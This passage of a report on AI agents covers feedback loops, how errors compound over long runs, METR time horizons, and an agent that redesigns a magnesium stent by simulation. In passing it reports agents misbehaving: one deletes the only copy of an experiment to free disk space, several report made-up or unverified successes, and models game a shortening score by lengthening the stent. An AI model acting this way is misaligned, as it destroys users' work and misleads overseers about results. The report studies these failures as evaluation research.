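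The main comparison used ToolBench, a collection of about 16,000 tools. More rounds of rewriting helped, but one round gave most of the improvement. A single rewrite based on all the available errors raised F1 by 4.45 points, while ten rounds, each based on a sample of the current errors, raised it by 4.65. The gain was 4.85 points when each of the ten rounds used all the errors, and 5.07 with thirty rounds of samples.

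The single rewrite still relied on outside feedback, because the researchers had first run the existing descriptions on labelled requests and collected the errors. Descriptions the model wrote without error data gained only 1.5 to 2.1 points in the same kind of test. The study therefore compares one round of feedback with many, and supports collecting errors before making a change.

Results from the Microsoft assistant itself are weaker evidence than they seem. Average F1 was 79.2 with either one rewrite or the repeated method, close to the 79.4 of descriptions that people had tuned by hand. But the repeated method stopped as soon as a description scored 90 on the training requests, and seven of the nine skills started at or above that level, so it never rewrote their descriptions.

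One rewrite probably did so well because the labelled requests were all available at the start. Correcting a description changes which requests go wrong, but it doesn't provide new requests to learn from. In the failing-test example, by contrast, the agent can see whether a correction works only after making it. A single call is most likely to be enough when all the useful evidence is available at once and the first answer doesn't determine what to look for next.

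Better instructions can also remove the need for a loop. Huang and colleagues found that in an earlier study's writing test with set constraints, some of the requirements appeared only in the request for corrections. With those prompts, seven calls raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When Huang and colleagues put all the requirements in the first prompt, one call scored 81.8, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1.

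A single call may also be enough when the tool itself can adapt to each result. The search through 1,024 changes follows a simple rule, and the version-control program Git has a built-in command for it. A model could call that command once and get back the faulty change after ten tests. Ordinary code would still run a loop, as in a workflow. An agent is needed only for the next step, which is to read the faulty change and work out why it caused the crash.

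More rounds of feedback do not fix every problem. Two of the assistant's skills partly overlapped with others, and no description could fully separate them. Zhou and colleagues recommend redesigning such skills instead of continuing to edit their descriptions.

### What a loop can compute in theory

In theory, a language model in a loop with unlimited external memory can perform any computation that a computer can. This is because it can simulate a Turing machine, a mathematical description of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules. At each step, the harness gives the model the machine's current state and the symbol at the current position. The model looks up the matching rule and replies with a symbol to write, a direction to move and a new state. The harness updates the tape and calls the model again. Some tables with only a few dozen rules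 can imitate any computer, so the model only needs to follow those rules correctly. A single pass through the network can do only a limited amount of computation.

We can infer little about practical skill from this. The computational power comes from the loop and the memory, and a few lines of ordinary code could replace the model. A model that can run any program may still fail to find the right one for a problem, and computation can't reveal what is in a file the agent hasn't opened. The argument also depends on the model never making a mistake, however many steps the computation takes.

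## How do errors build up in a long run?

An agent that rarely makes mistakes can still fail most long tasks, because every extra step is another chance to go wrong. The simplest model of this assumes that a task has N necessary steps, that the agent gets each one right with the same probability p, and that one mistake ruins the task. If mistakes at different steps are independent, the probability of success is

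pᴺ

At p = 0.99, the probability of success, pᴺ, falls below one half at 69 steps. Solving pᴺ = s for N gives N = ln s / ln p, the number of steps an agent can take and still succeed with probability s. The table rounds N down to whole steps.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 68 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 692 | 223 | 10 |
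| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the possible run about ten times longer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is, since a rise in accuracy from 99% to 99.9% barely changes the score on a one-step test. The possible run also gets much shorter when more runs must succeed. In the table, an agent with 99.9% accuracy can attempt 692 steps if half its runs may fail, but only ten if 99% of them must succeed.

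N counts the steps a task requires, which may be far fewer than the steps an agent takes. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of buying wireless headphones online for under $200, which takes at least eight actions. If an agent takes 50 because it keeps failing at one of them, N is still eight.

Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the formula assumes mistakes are independent and never repaired. Real agents' mistakes tend to cluster, and the agents can sometimes undo them.

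### Mistakes in 2,518 agent runs

The most detailed evidence comes from *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026). They studied 2,518 agent runs: 1,851 from TerminalBench, where agents carry out tasks in a computer terminal, 565 from the software tasks of SWE-bench, and 102 from a benchmark of biological data analysis. Terminal and software runs averaged about 30 steps, and the longest runs in the collection reached 200.

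Two people independently marked the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. A step counted as a mistake if it changed the state of the task, was wrong given what the agent knew at the time, and led away from a solution. The software and terminal runs also have a label for every step. The researchers released 1,423 of the labelled runs as a benchmark called TRAVERSE.

In software tasks, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In terminal tasks, which the researchers call computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

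These figures are enough for a two-state model, in which each step is either correct or wrong and its chances depend only on the step before. Let w be the share of software steps that are wrong in the long run. Wrong steps can follow correct ones or other wrong ones, so

w = 0.030 × (1 − w) + 0.404 × w

which gives w = 0.030 / 0.626, or about 4.8%. Once an agent makes a mistake, it makes 1.7 wrong steps in a row on average. The same calculation for computer use gives 11.2% of steps wrong, in stretches averaging 2.4 steps.

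When mistakes cluster, they fall in fewer runs. If 4.8% of steps were wrong independently of one another, about 25% of 28-step runs would contain no mistakes. In the two-state model, about 43% (0.97²⁸) contain none, although the share of wrong steps is almost the same.

### A correct step is not a repaired task

A step can be correct while the damage from an earlier one remains. If an agent overwrites the only copy of a data file and then lists the folder's contents without error, the second step is correct but the data is still gone. The two-state model may therefore make agents seem to recover faster than they do, since about six in ten wrong steps in software tasks are followed immediately by a correct one.

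Rahman and colleagues counted a run as recovered only if the agent went on to solve the task. Agents recovered in 30.5% of the runs in which they made a mistake. In 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs, the last step was correct, so a person who checked only that step would have seen nothing wrong.

A better estimate of success needs the probability q that a run has no mistakes and the probability r that an agent recovers when it does make one:

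q + (1 − q) × r

With q = 0.43 from the software model and r = 0.305, the estimated success rate is about 60%, compared with 43% without recovery. This estimate is rough because r combines different kinds of task. It is also somewhat optimistic because it assumes that every run without a marked mistake succeeds, but about 43% of failed runs went wrong gradually, with no single turning point.

The first mistake was most often in reasoning or planning (46% of the runs that went wrong). Invalid commands and other faulty actions were more common overall, but most followed from an earlier error. Two language models classified each mistake as either new or a consequence of an earlier one. The share of new mistakes fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third.

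An agent can make a serious mistake in a run that is still scored as solved. One agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark counted the task as solved. Other agents reported successes they had made up.

### Why software agents recover more often

Software agents overlooked 76% of their mistakes but still solved the task 72% of the time. Computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong but solved only 19% of their tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. Tests can expose an error that the agent's reasoning missed and then confirm the correction. Many terminal tasks offer no such check, so an agent may know it has a problem but not whether its next attempt has fixed it.

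This explanation fits the earlier finding that models correct themselves poorly without outside information. But the two groups of runs also differed in their tasks and models, so the comparison is not an experiment. Rahman and colleagues describe the recovery figures and the differences between domains as directional because they come from smaller samples. Terminal runs make up nearly three quarters of the collection, so the overall recovery rate of 30.5% mostly reflects computer use and probably understates how often coding agents recover.

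Feedback also doesn't help if the agent ignores it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. In 68 of them, or 72%, the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the run failed. The agents acted on it in only seven runs. In 41, an agent had the evidence in its input but never mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on unchanged. For example, one agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

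When the agents did respond to a problem, they usually tried again or made a new plan, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the same problem returned in another form. Restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough to fix it in only 35 runs, because in most of the others the error came from the plan or the instructions and would have happened again.

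The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents notice such evidence and save the run. A language model annotated the runs, and the researchers had no human check on most of its judgments. In the runs where a human had already labeled the step where the error began, the model's choice was within one step of that label 59% of the time. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the examples show that an agent can fail even when its transcript already contains the information it needs.

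A separate verifier can use evidence that the agent missed. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model called Scout to find mistakes in trajectories. Six much larger models each found the exact first mistake in fewer than a third of the software and computer-use runs. When Scout chose among several attempts at each task, success on Terminal-Bench 2.0 reached 90.2%, compared with 81.8% for single attempts by Claude Opus 4.6. The gain on SWE-bench Verified was smaller, from 75.6% to 78.0%. This is best-of-N sampling with a trained verifier, so it selects runs in which the agent avoided or repaired mistakes, but it doesn't teach the agent to recover from them.

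### Do mistakes cause more mistakes?

The clustering in these runs doesn't prove that one mistake causes the next. A weak model on a hard task will make many mistakes throughout, while a strong model on an easy task will make few. If researchers pool both kinds of run, mistakes will tend to follow other mistakes even if none of them affects a later one.

Sinha and colleagues put mistakes into the transcript to test whether they had a causal effect. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number. At every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Almost all the models got the first turn right, but the best in the main comparison, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

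Sinha and colleagues then replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Language models are trained to continue text in keeping with what came before, so a transcript full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

Some larger models, with over 200 billion weights, were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but they too got worse as the history filled with errors. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on kept their accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to imitate the transcript. They also had no access to their reasoning from previous turns and did not refer back to their old answers.

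This suggests that self-conditioning is a smaller problem for current agents, most of which reason before they act. But in the experiment, a turn counted as correct if the model added the new number correctly, even if the total was already wrong. In a software project, a wrong edit changes the files that later steps depend on, and the agent has to work with those files even if it ignores its past answers.

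### Does success fall faster than pᴺ?

If mistakes make further mistakes more likely, long tasks should fail more often than pᴺ predicts. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) concludes that they do, based on 23,392 runs with ten open-weight models. It compares short tasks, which take a person up to five minutes, with long ones, which take 30 minutes to two hours, and assumes that a long task has four times as many steps. Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of the short tasks, which predicts a success rate of 0.758⁴, or 33.0%, on the long ones, but it solved only 22.2% of them.

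The study's other results don't support such a general conclusion. Eight of the ten models did better on long tasks than the same formula predicted. DeepSeek V3, for example, solved 84.8%, against a predicted 74.5%. On medium tasks, which Khanal and colleagues treat as twice as long as short ones, six of the ten did worse than predicted. The assumed number of steps is also doubtful, because the study itself reports that a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25.

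*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) avoided this problem by using artificial tasks with a known number of steps, such as updating account balances. A curve of the form pᴺ fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But within long runs, the share of correct steps fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last, so p was not constant. A pᴺ curve can therefore fit the overall results even when its assumptions are wrong.

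Success can also fall much faster than a constant error rate per step would predict. In one of Mittal's tasks, the agent had to follow a hidden chain of links, using a tool to reveal each one. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of runs with eight links. At the same error rate per link, it would have succeeded in 76% of runs with sixteen, but it succeeded in 13%. The models in this study are old by current standards, so these figures are weak evidence of how far today's agents can get.

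Mittal also found that success fell faster when the model saw a shortened history, whereas Sinha and colleagues had found that removing the history reduced self-conditioning. The two results are compatible because shortening a transcript, as compaction does, can remove both old errors and information the agent still needs.

Differences between tasks can make success fall more slowly than pᴺ. Suppose an agent has a step accuracy of 99.9% on half its tasks and 98.1% on the rest, an average of 99%. With 100 steps per task, it succeeds on 90% of the easier tasks and 15% of the harder ones, or 53% overall. The formula with p = 0.99 gives only 37%. Clustering within a run and variation between tasks can shift a measured curve in different directions, and no single rule seems to cover every case. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, lists whether any general theory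 can predict reliability over long runs as an open question.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts that an agent using the model will succeed half the time. The horizon does not measure how long the agent works, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

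The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR pays experienced professionals to do the task and averages the times of those who succeed. The agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates success to the logarithm of human time, which has the form

1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. When t = h, the result is one half whatever the value of b.

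A model with a two-hour horizon can have a chance of success far from 50% on a particular two-hour task. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This is further evidence that success depends heavily on features of the task other than its length.

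Horizons have grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates as 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set and left few failures from which to estimate the upper limit. In May 2026 METR added an estimate of about 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

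*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes new measurements that METR published in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse at tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

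Before the update, METR's chart showed the horizon doubling about every four months. In the pᴺ model, doubling the horizon requires roughly halving the error rate per step, so the trend could reflect steady progress in avoiding mistakes. Better recovery from mistakes would also lengthen the horizon, and METR's figures don't separate the two effects.

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

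Equal increases in the horizon may not be equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, but that going from 30 minutes to 5 hours was much harder than going from 3 minutes to 30. If the number of steps grew in proportion to human time, a model that solved 95% of the 2-minute tasks would solve only 46% of the 30-minute ones. Human time is therefore a poor substitute for the number of steps, at least for short tasks.

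The AI critic Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% success is a low standard and a poor measure of reliability. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are shorter but have grown at a similar rate. It doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

A more serious limitation is the kind of task METR uses. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks have automatic scoring and that very few of them penalize a single mistake. Both features make recovery easier than in much real work, where an agent may get no clear signal that it has gone wrong or may be unable to undo the damage. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from usage data at OpenAI and Google that horizons on real research work are much shorter than METR's chart implies. Naam also argues from these data that OpenAI's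 80% horizon grew more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from the chart predicted.

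## How does an agent redesign a part through simulation?

A coding agent can often run its tests in seconds and try again many times. An engineer who changes the shape of a metal part may wait hours for a simulation to show whether the change helped, so each choice of what to try next matters more. *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (Starostina, Hermann and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that could run up to 15 simulations, of about two hours each, to improve a magnesium stent, a small tubular scaffold that holds a narrowed blood vessel open. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and lowered the strain in the stent's most heavily strained parts by 32%.

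### The stent and its simulation

A doctor squeezes the stent onto a balloon, a step called crimping, then guides it to the narrowing and inflates the balloon. The stent has five zigzag rings joined by short links, and it widens because the zigzags open at their bends, called crowns. Magnesium dissolves in the body over time, but it tolerates much less stretching than the metals in permanent stents. Too much strain in the crowns can damage it.

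Strain is the change in length of a piece of material divided by its original length, and plastic strain is the strain that remains after the load is removed. Finite-element simulation calculates both. It divides the part into small blocks, called elements, that meet at shared points, called nodes. A formula for the material gives the forces each element exerts when it deforms, and the solver searches for node positions at which all the forces balance.

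The solver can find the balance for a slightly stretched plate in one step. The stent bends far out of shape, deforms permanently and presses against the balloon, so its stiffness changes as it opens. The solver therefore has to expand it in small increments and find a new balance after each one. With about 37,000 elements, this took about two hours on one processor core. Starostina and colleagues left out crimping and replaced the balloon with a rigid cylinder to keep the time down.

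### The score, the limits and the 1,650 values

The score, Q, summarises the strain in the stent's 60 crowns, and lower is better. A program averages the strain in the five most strained elements of each crown, and Q is the 90th percentile of those 60 averages. Six crowns lie above Q, so the agent can't lower it much by repairing a single bad spot. The original design has a Q of 0.1604.

A stent that opened less would have lower strain but would hold the vessel less open, so the design must also meet several limits. After the cylinder withdraws, the stent's inner diameter must be at least 21.249 mm, which is 0.01 mm less than the original's. Stents get shorter as they widen, and this one may shorten by at most 1.3605 mm. It must not contain more metal than the original or be longer than 41 mm.

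The agent could redesign the stent only by changing values in a list that the researchers had written. Each crown has a width, a narrowing at the tip, a shift along the stent and up to six smooth bumps on its edges. Each bump has four values: which edge it is on, where its centre is, how far it reaches and how much metal it adds or removes. That makes 27 values per crown and 1,620 for all 60 crowns. The eight links have three values each, and a few shared settings bring the total to about 1,650.

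### One round of the loop

The agent began with a description of the problem and the simulated results of the original design. It could run Python programs on the full results, which included the strain in every element, and look at the plots it drew.

The agent proposed a change by writing a design file that listed only the values that differed from the shared settings. For example, a file might add metal to the outer edge of the crown in ring 2 at 150° around the tube and remove some from its inner edge. A check that didn't use up a simulation then applied the design rules, built the solid shape in computer-aided design (CAD) software and reported its volume. If a file failed the check, the agent could correct it before running a simulation.

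The agent then submitted up to three designs at once, each with reasons and a prediction of the results. Ordinary software divided each shape into elements, ran the solver and calculated the score. The agent got back the score, the margin on each limit and the strain in every crown, link and ring. These results used the same names as the design file, so if the strain was high at ring 2, 150°, the agent could find the entry that could change it.

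### Six rounds of designs

Starostina and colleagues first ran pilot sessions while they were still building the loop. They then started a clean run, in which the agent had all the controls from the beginning and no information from the pilots. The original design used one of the 15 simulations, and the agent used the other 14 for its own designs, in four rounds of three and two rounds of one.

Before the first round, the agent ran five Python programs, looked at one plot and made three free checks. It then submitted three designs. One lengthened the straight legs between the crowns, another widened the crown tips, and the third gave every crown a new edge profile. The table compares them with the final design and with the original as rebuilt by the agent's own pipeline.

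| Design | Predicted Q | Simulated Q | Inner diameter (at least 21.249 mm) | Shortening (at most 1.3605 mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.1599 | 21.259 | 1.329 |
| Longer legs | 0.146 | 0.1359 | 21.185 | 1.146 |
| Wider crown tips | 0.148 | 0.1667 | 21.296 | 1.430 |
| New edge profiles | 0.141 | 0.1212 | 21.272 | 1.440 |
| Final design | not given | 0.1085 | 21.252 | 1.202 |

Each of the first three designs broke a limit. The agent had predicted that two of them would come out slightly too narrow, so it seems to have treated them partly as experiments. The results also suggested what to try next, since longer legs had reduced both the shortening and the diameter, while the new profiles had slightly increased both.

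In the next three rounds, the agent kept the edge profiles and lengthened the legs, first by 13% and then by 21%, compared with 49% in the first round. In the fifth round, it corrected 20 crowns, mostly with bumps of only 0.01 to 0.02 mm, which produced the best design. The only design in the sixth round was slightly worse, so the agent chose the one from the fifth. It wrote in its closing summary that the largest improvement "came from spreading crown bending, not simply thinning struts" (the metal bars of the zigzag).

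Two nearly identical designs can get different scores because the software divides each new shape into elements from scratch. To measure the effect, Starostina and colleagues rebuilt four designs with struts a thousandth of a millimetre thinner, and the scores changed by up to 0.003. They treat any difference of 0.004 or less as noise. The whole improvement, from 0.1604 to 0.1085, is about 13 times that threshold. But in the last two rounds no crown edge moved by more than 0.04 mm, too little to change the score by more than the noise.

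The search was also smaller than it sounds from the figure of 1,650 values. The agent set 1,263 of them at least once, but most designs used only two or three crown shapes, which a short program copied to every crown of the same kind. Such a design takes 27 to 40 values if each shape is counted once. Still, the agent had to choose this simpler structure itself, whereas a person usually does so before a conventional optimiser can start.

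The run took 35 hours, mostly because shared software licences rarely allowed two simulations at once. It needed only 30 model calls, which cost $19.44. The model's output accounted for $1.81 of that, which is about 36,000 tokens at $50 per million, the price given in Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*. The rest paid for rereading the transcript. Two thirds of the bill came from the six calls that followed simulations, because the prompt cache had expired during the wait. The $19.44 excludes the simulations, the software licences and the researchers' time.

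### How much did feedback contribute?

In a pilot session, GPT-6 Astra received the original design's results and made one proposal without using tools. It suggested struts of a uniform 0.86 mm with no narrowing at the crown tips, which lowered Q by 7.5%. We can't credit the difference between this and the loop's 32% to the loop alone, because the single call also had far fewer settings to adjust, no way to analyse the full results and a lower level of reasoning effort.

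The first round of the clean run is a better baseline, because the agent already had the same controls and tools as in later rounds. At that point it had detailed results for the original stent but had not seen a simulation of any of its own designs. The best design from that round lowered Q by 24%, three quarters of the final gain. Later rounds added only eight percentage points to that reduction.

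However, the 24% design shortened by 1.440 mm, over the limit. Starostina and colleagues count it as valid only under a looser rule for comparing methods. That rule allows another 0.17 mm because the measured shortening can vary by that much between rebuilds. Under the limit the agent was given, the first round produced no valid improvement, and the agent needed feedback to get any gain. An agent that knew it had only one round might have designed more cautiously, so this result probably overstates the value of the later rounds.

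The experiment also lacks a best-of-N control. The researchers could have asked for 14 designs based only on the original results and simulated them all. Since the first three designs ranged from 4% worse than the original to 24% better, the best of 14 might have beaten 24%. Without that comparison, it isn't clear how much of the later gain came from reading results and how much from making more attempts.

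Some of the first improvement came from what the model had learned in training. When Starostina and colleagues repeated the single call without the table of crown strains, the model proposed the same kind of change, about half as large. In another version, they kept the numbers but removed every reference to the physics, and the model moved a link away from a crown near one of the simulation's artificial supports. This did not improve Q and increased the shortening by 66%.

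### Shuffling the results

To test whether the agent used the later results, Starostina and colleagues replayed the clean run up to a chosen point and let the agent continue with either real or shuffled data. The shuffled data swapped strains between crowns of the same kind, so the numbers looked plausible but the high strains appeared in the wrong places. From each of two starting points, they ran two continuations on real data and two on shuffled data. Every continuation stopped at its next round of designs, which the researchers built but did not simulate.

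After the first round, the agent's predictions followed the data it saw. With shuffled results, it named 18 crowns it expected to be among the most strained in its new designs. Of these, 14 were among the five highest in the shuffled table, and only one was among the five that were actually most strained. With real results, 12 of 18 were among the true top five. The designs themselves showed no such difference, because the agent was then mainly trying to correct the excess shortening, which the shuffle had left unchanged.

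The designs did differ just before the fifth round, when the clean run had begun correcting individual crowns. Both continuations with real results aimed changes at the crowns under the most strain. One widened crowns in line with their strain, and the other lengthened three of the five most strained. Neither continuation with shuffled results did this, and neither placed its main reinforcement on the falsely labelled crowns. The agent instead changed settings shared by the whole stent, and the test can't show why.

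This is good evidence that the agent reads the results and uses them to choose its changes, though two continuations per version are too few to estimate the effect reliably. It doesn't show that the changes improved the stent. None of these designs was simulated, and in the clean run the crown-by-crown corrections changed the score by less than the noise. The measurable gains came earlier, from changes to whole groups of crowns, which the shuffle did not test.

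The agent's predictions also became more accurate, which is further evidence that it learned during the run. Its predictions of Q were wrong by 0.010 to 0.020 in the first round and by at most 0.0035 from the fourth round on. Its errors on the inner diameter fell from at least 0.03 mm to at most 0.005 mm, which helped it finish only 0.003 mm inside the limit. Some of this improvement is unsurprising, because later designs differed less from ones the agent had already simulated.

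### Comparison with Tosca

Tosca is an industrial program for improving the shapes of parts. According to its manual, *Models for Shape Optimization*, it calculates new positions for a part's surface nodes from the stress there, then adjusts the rest of the mesh to fit. On the stent, it could move about 17,600 surface nodes. It works on the mesh rather than the CAD design, so it has no setting for a dimension such as leg length. Ansys, a competitor, recommends this type of method in its manual, *Shape Optimization Shape Processing*, for local adjustments in the final stage of design, but says its own version can also handle large changes.

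Starostina and colleagues gave Tosca 15 simulations starting from the original design and another 15 starting from the uniform-strut design that GPT-6 Astra had proposed in a single call. The table compares the best valid design from each run with the original stent.

| Method | Q | Most strained element | Most strained crown | Median crown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, clean run | −32% | −32% | −32% | −31% |
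| Tosca, from the original | −10% | +5% | −3% | −11% |
| Tosca, from the single-call design | −20% | −17% | −21% | −20% |

Starting from the original design, Tosca reached its best score at the third simulation and then got slightly worse. Its objective was to lower the peak stress on the surfaces it could move, and that stress kept falling, to 39% below its starting value. But strain built up in small areas around the links and supports that the researchers had set it to leave unchanged. Some of that strain was far beyond the range of the material data, where the simulated stress stops rising, so a program guided by stress can't detect further increases in strain.

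Tosca did better when it started from the single-call design, which had wider crown tips and had not reached the volume and shortening limits. It lowered Q by a further 14%, or 12% when the researchers measured both the starting design and the result on fresh meshes, partly by thinning the legs and moving their metal to the crowns. The agent couldn't make that change because its design files give each leg the same width as its crown. At the end of its run, the agent listed the controls it lacked and put separate leg widths first.

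These results don't show that the agent is better than Tosca used by an expert. The agent was given the score and all the limits, while Tosca was given a substitute target and only the limit on metal volume. Two Tosca set-ups closer to the real score failed to beat the original design in the simulations they completed, but Starostina and colleagues say that an expert who changed the set-up might well succeed. They also compared language models with conventional optimisers on two simpler problems, a plate with a hole and a single crown, but the agent worked on the full stent only twice, with one model. The 32% comes from one run, so nobody yet knows how much the result would vary between runs.

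### A check in a more detailed model

The agent's simulations left out crimping, which bends the crowns in the opposite direction before the balloon opens them. Chen, Chen and colleagues warn in *In vivo and in vitro evaluation of a biodegradable magnesium vascular stent* that this omission can mislead stent designers. Dirk Steglich, who works at the same research centre as several of Starostina's team, therefore ran one of the agent's designs through a model that the agent never saw. This model covered the whole process, including the growth of damage in the metal, and took 17 hours to run for the original stent and 39 for the agent's.

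The design came from the pilot sessions and had lowered Q by about 25% in the simpler model. In the full model, the equivalent figure was 14% lower than for the original design, and the most strained crown improved by 24%. Damage starts as tiny holes in the metal, which join up as they grow. At the most damaged spot, this began when the stent had opened to 16.1 mm, compared with 15.2 mm for the original. At full expansion, holes made up 1.2% of the metal there, compared with 3.4% in the original.

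The new design was worse in three ways that the score didn't measure. It spread the strain over more metal, so 8.6% of the stent passed the threshold at which holes start to join, up from 7.0%. It also needed about 16% more force to crimp, and neighbouring crown tips touched when it was fully compressed. In a more realistic model, the improvement was little more than half its original size. The final design from the clean run hasn't been checked in that model.

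A simulated stent also needs much more work before it can become a medical device. Chen and colleagues improved a magnesium stent with a conventional method that ran for 72 iterations on a flat model of one strut. They then laser-cut real stents, expanded and compressed them on the bench, and implanted coated ones in the arteries of 12 rabbits, which they followed for up to five months. Starostina and colleagues made no physical stent. For 3D-printed polymer stents, *Computational analysis of mechanical performance for 3D-printed biodegradable PLA cardiovascular stents* (2026) recommends using finite-element results to compare designs, not to predict exactly what a manufactured stent will do. The same caution seems sensible for Starostina and colleagues' results.

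### Loopholes in the score

An agent can improve a badly defined score without improving the part, a problem known as reward hacking. Starostina and colleagues found an example in the single-call tests. Regulators and engineers often think of shortening as a percentage of a stent's length. The original stent is 38.74 mm long and shortens by 1.33 mm, or 3.4%. At the same percentage, a 41 mm stent could shorten by 1.41 mm. Two of the three answers from calls that described the part as a stent lengthened it, which lowered the percentage without real benefit. The researchers therefore set the limit on shortening in millimetres.

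Their protocol closed three other loopholes. They fixed the score and limits before the first model call and report any looser rule separately, so nobody could choose the most favorable rule after seeing the results. A design that the software couldn't build or solve still used up a simulation and counted as a failure, so submitting shapes that broke the software gave no advantage. Two designs counted as different only if their scores differed by more than the noise.

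Even a sound limit leaves the agent some room to exploit. The final stent is about 0.007 mm narrower inside than the original, because the agent used most of the 0.01 mm that the rules allowed. That is harmless here, but engineers should only set a tolerance that they are willing to let an agent use in full.

### What people still had to supply

No one intervened during the clean run, but the researchers had already done much of the work by writing the simulation set-up, the score and limits, the software that turned results into tables, and the list of values the agent could change. That list took the most work and applies only to this type of stent. It also fixes the number of rings, crowns and links, so the agent couldn't invent a different layout.

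The list had grown during the pilot sessions. After editing individual crowns, the agent asked for smooth local reinforcement and more varied inner curves, and the researchers added the edge bumps. The best design in the clean run's first round depended on those bumps. The clean run started without any record of the pilots, but it still benefited from what they had shown about which controls were useful.

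The researchers didn't let the agent set up the simulation because models sometimes got this wrong when tested. They asked six models to set up a study of a simple metal bar whose best shape was already known. Five produced a working study in most of their sessions. The sixth, Qwen 3.5, did so in only one of nine. In three of its failed sessions, it accepted a simulation that ran but measured the wrong thing, such as a bar with no pulling force on it, and reported success. More rounds of feedback can't correct an error like that, because every result the agent receives comes from the same faulty simulation.

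## When does an agent beat a conventional optimiser?

Engineers had programs for improving designs long before language models existed. Most of these programs use only a part's scores, with no other information about the part. They fall into three broad families. One needs the design to have few variables, another needs many simulations, and the third needs derivatives. A problem with a slow simulation may not meet these requirements.

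### What conventional optimisers need

Bayesian optimisation builds a statistical model, called a surrogate, of how the score depends on the design. The surrogate gives a predicted score for any untried design, along with an uncertainty that grows with distance from the designs already simulated. An acquisition function combines the predicted score and the uncertainty into one number for each candidate, and the optimiser simulates the candidate with the highest number (Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch*).

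Suppose the lowest cost so far is 100. The surrogate predicts 98 for design A, with a standard deviation of 1, and 103 for design B, with a standard deviation of 10. A common acquisition function is expected improvement, the average amount by which a design would beat the best so far, counting a worse result as zero. If errors are normally distributed, expected improvement is about 2.0 for A and 2.7 for B. The optimiser therefore tries B, which is probably worse than the current best but could be much better.

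When there are many variables, a few simulations provide the surrogate with little information about most of the possible designs. Starostina and colleagues note that even the smallest tests of Bayesian methods built for many variables used 50 to 500 simulations. One such method needed 20 to 30 simulations just to find which two of 100 variables mattered.

Evolutionary search changes designs at random and keeps the better ones. The simplest version, the (1+1) evolution strategy, makes one altered copy of the current design and switches to the copy if it scores better. A more elaborate version, CMA-ES, draws designs from a normal distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards those that scored well. These methods can handle almost any kind of variable, including whether to install a machine. But most random changes make a good design worse, so the search may take hundreds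 of simulations.

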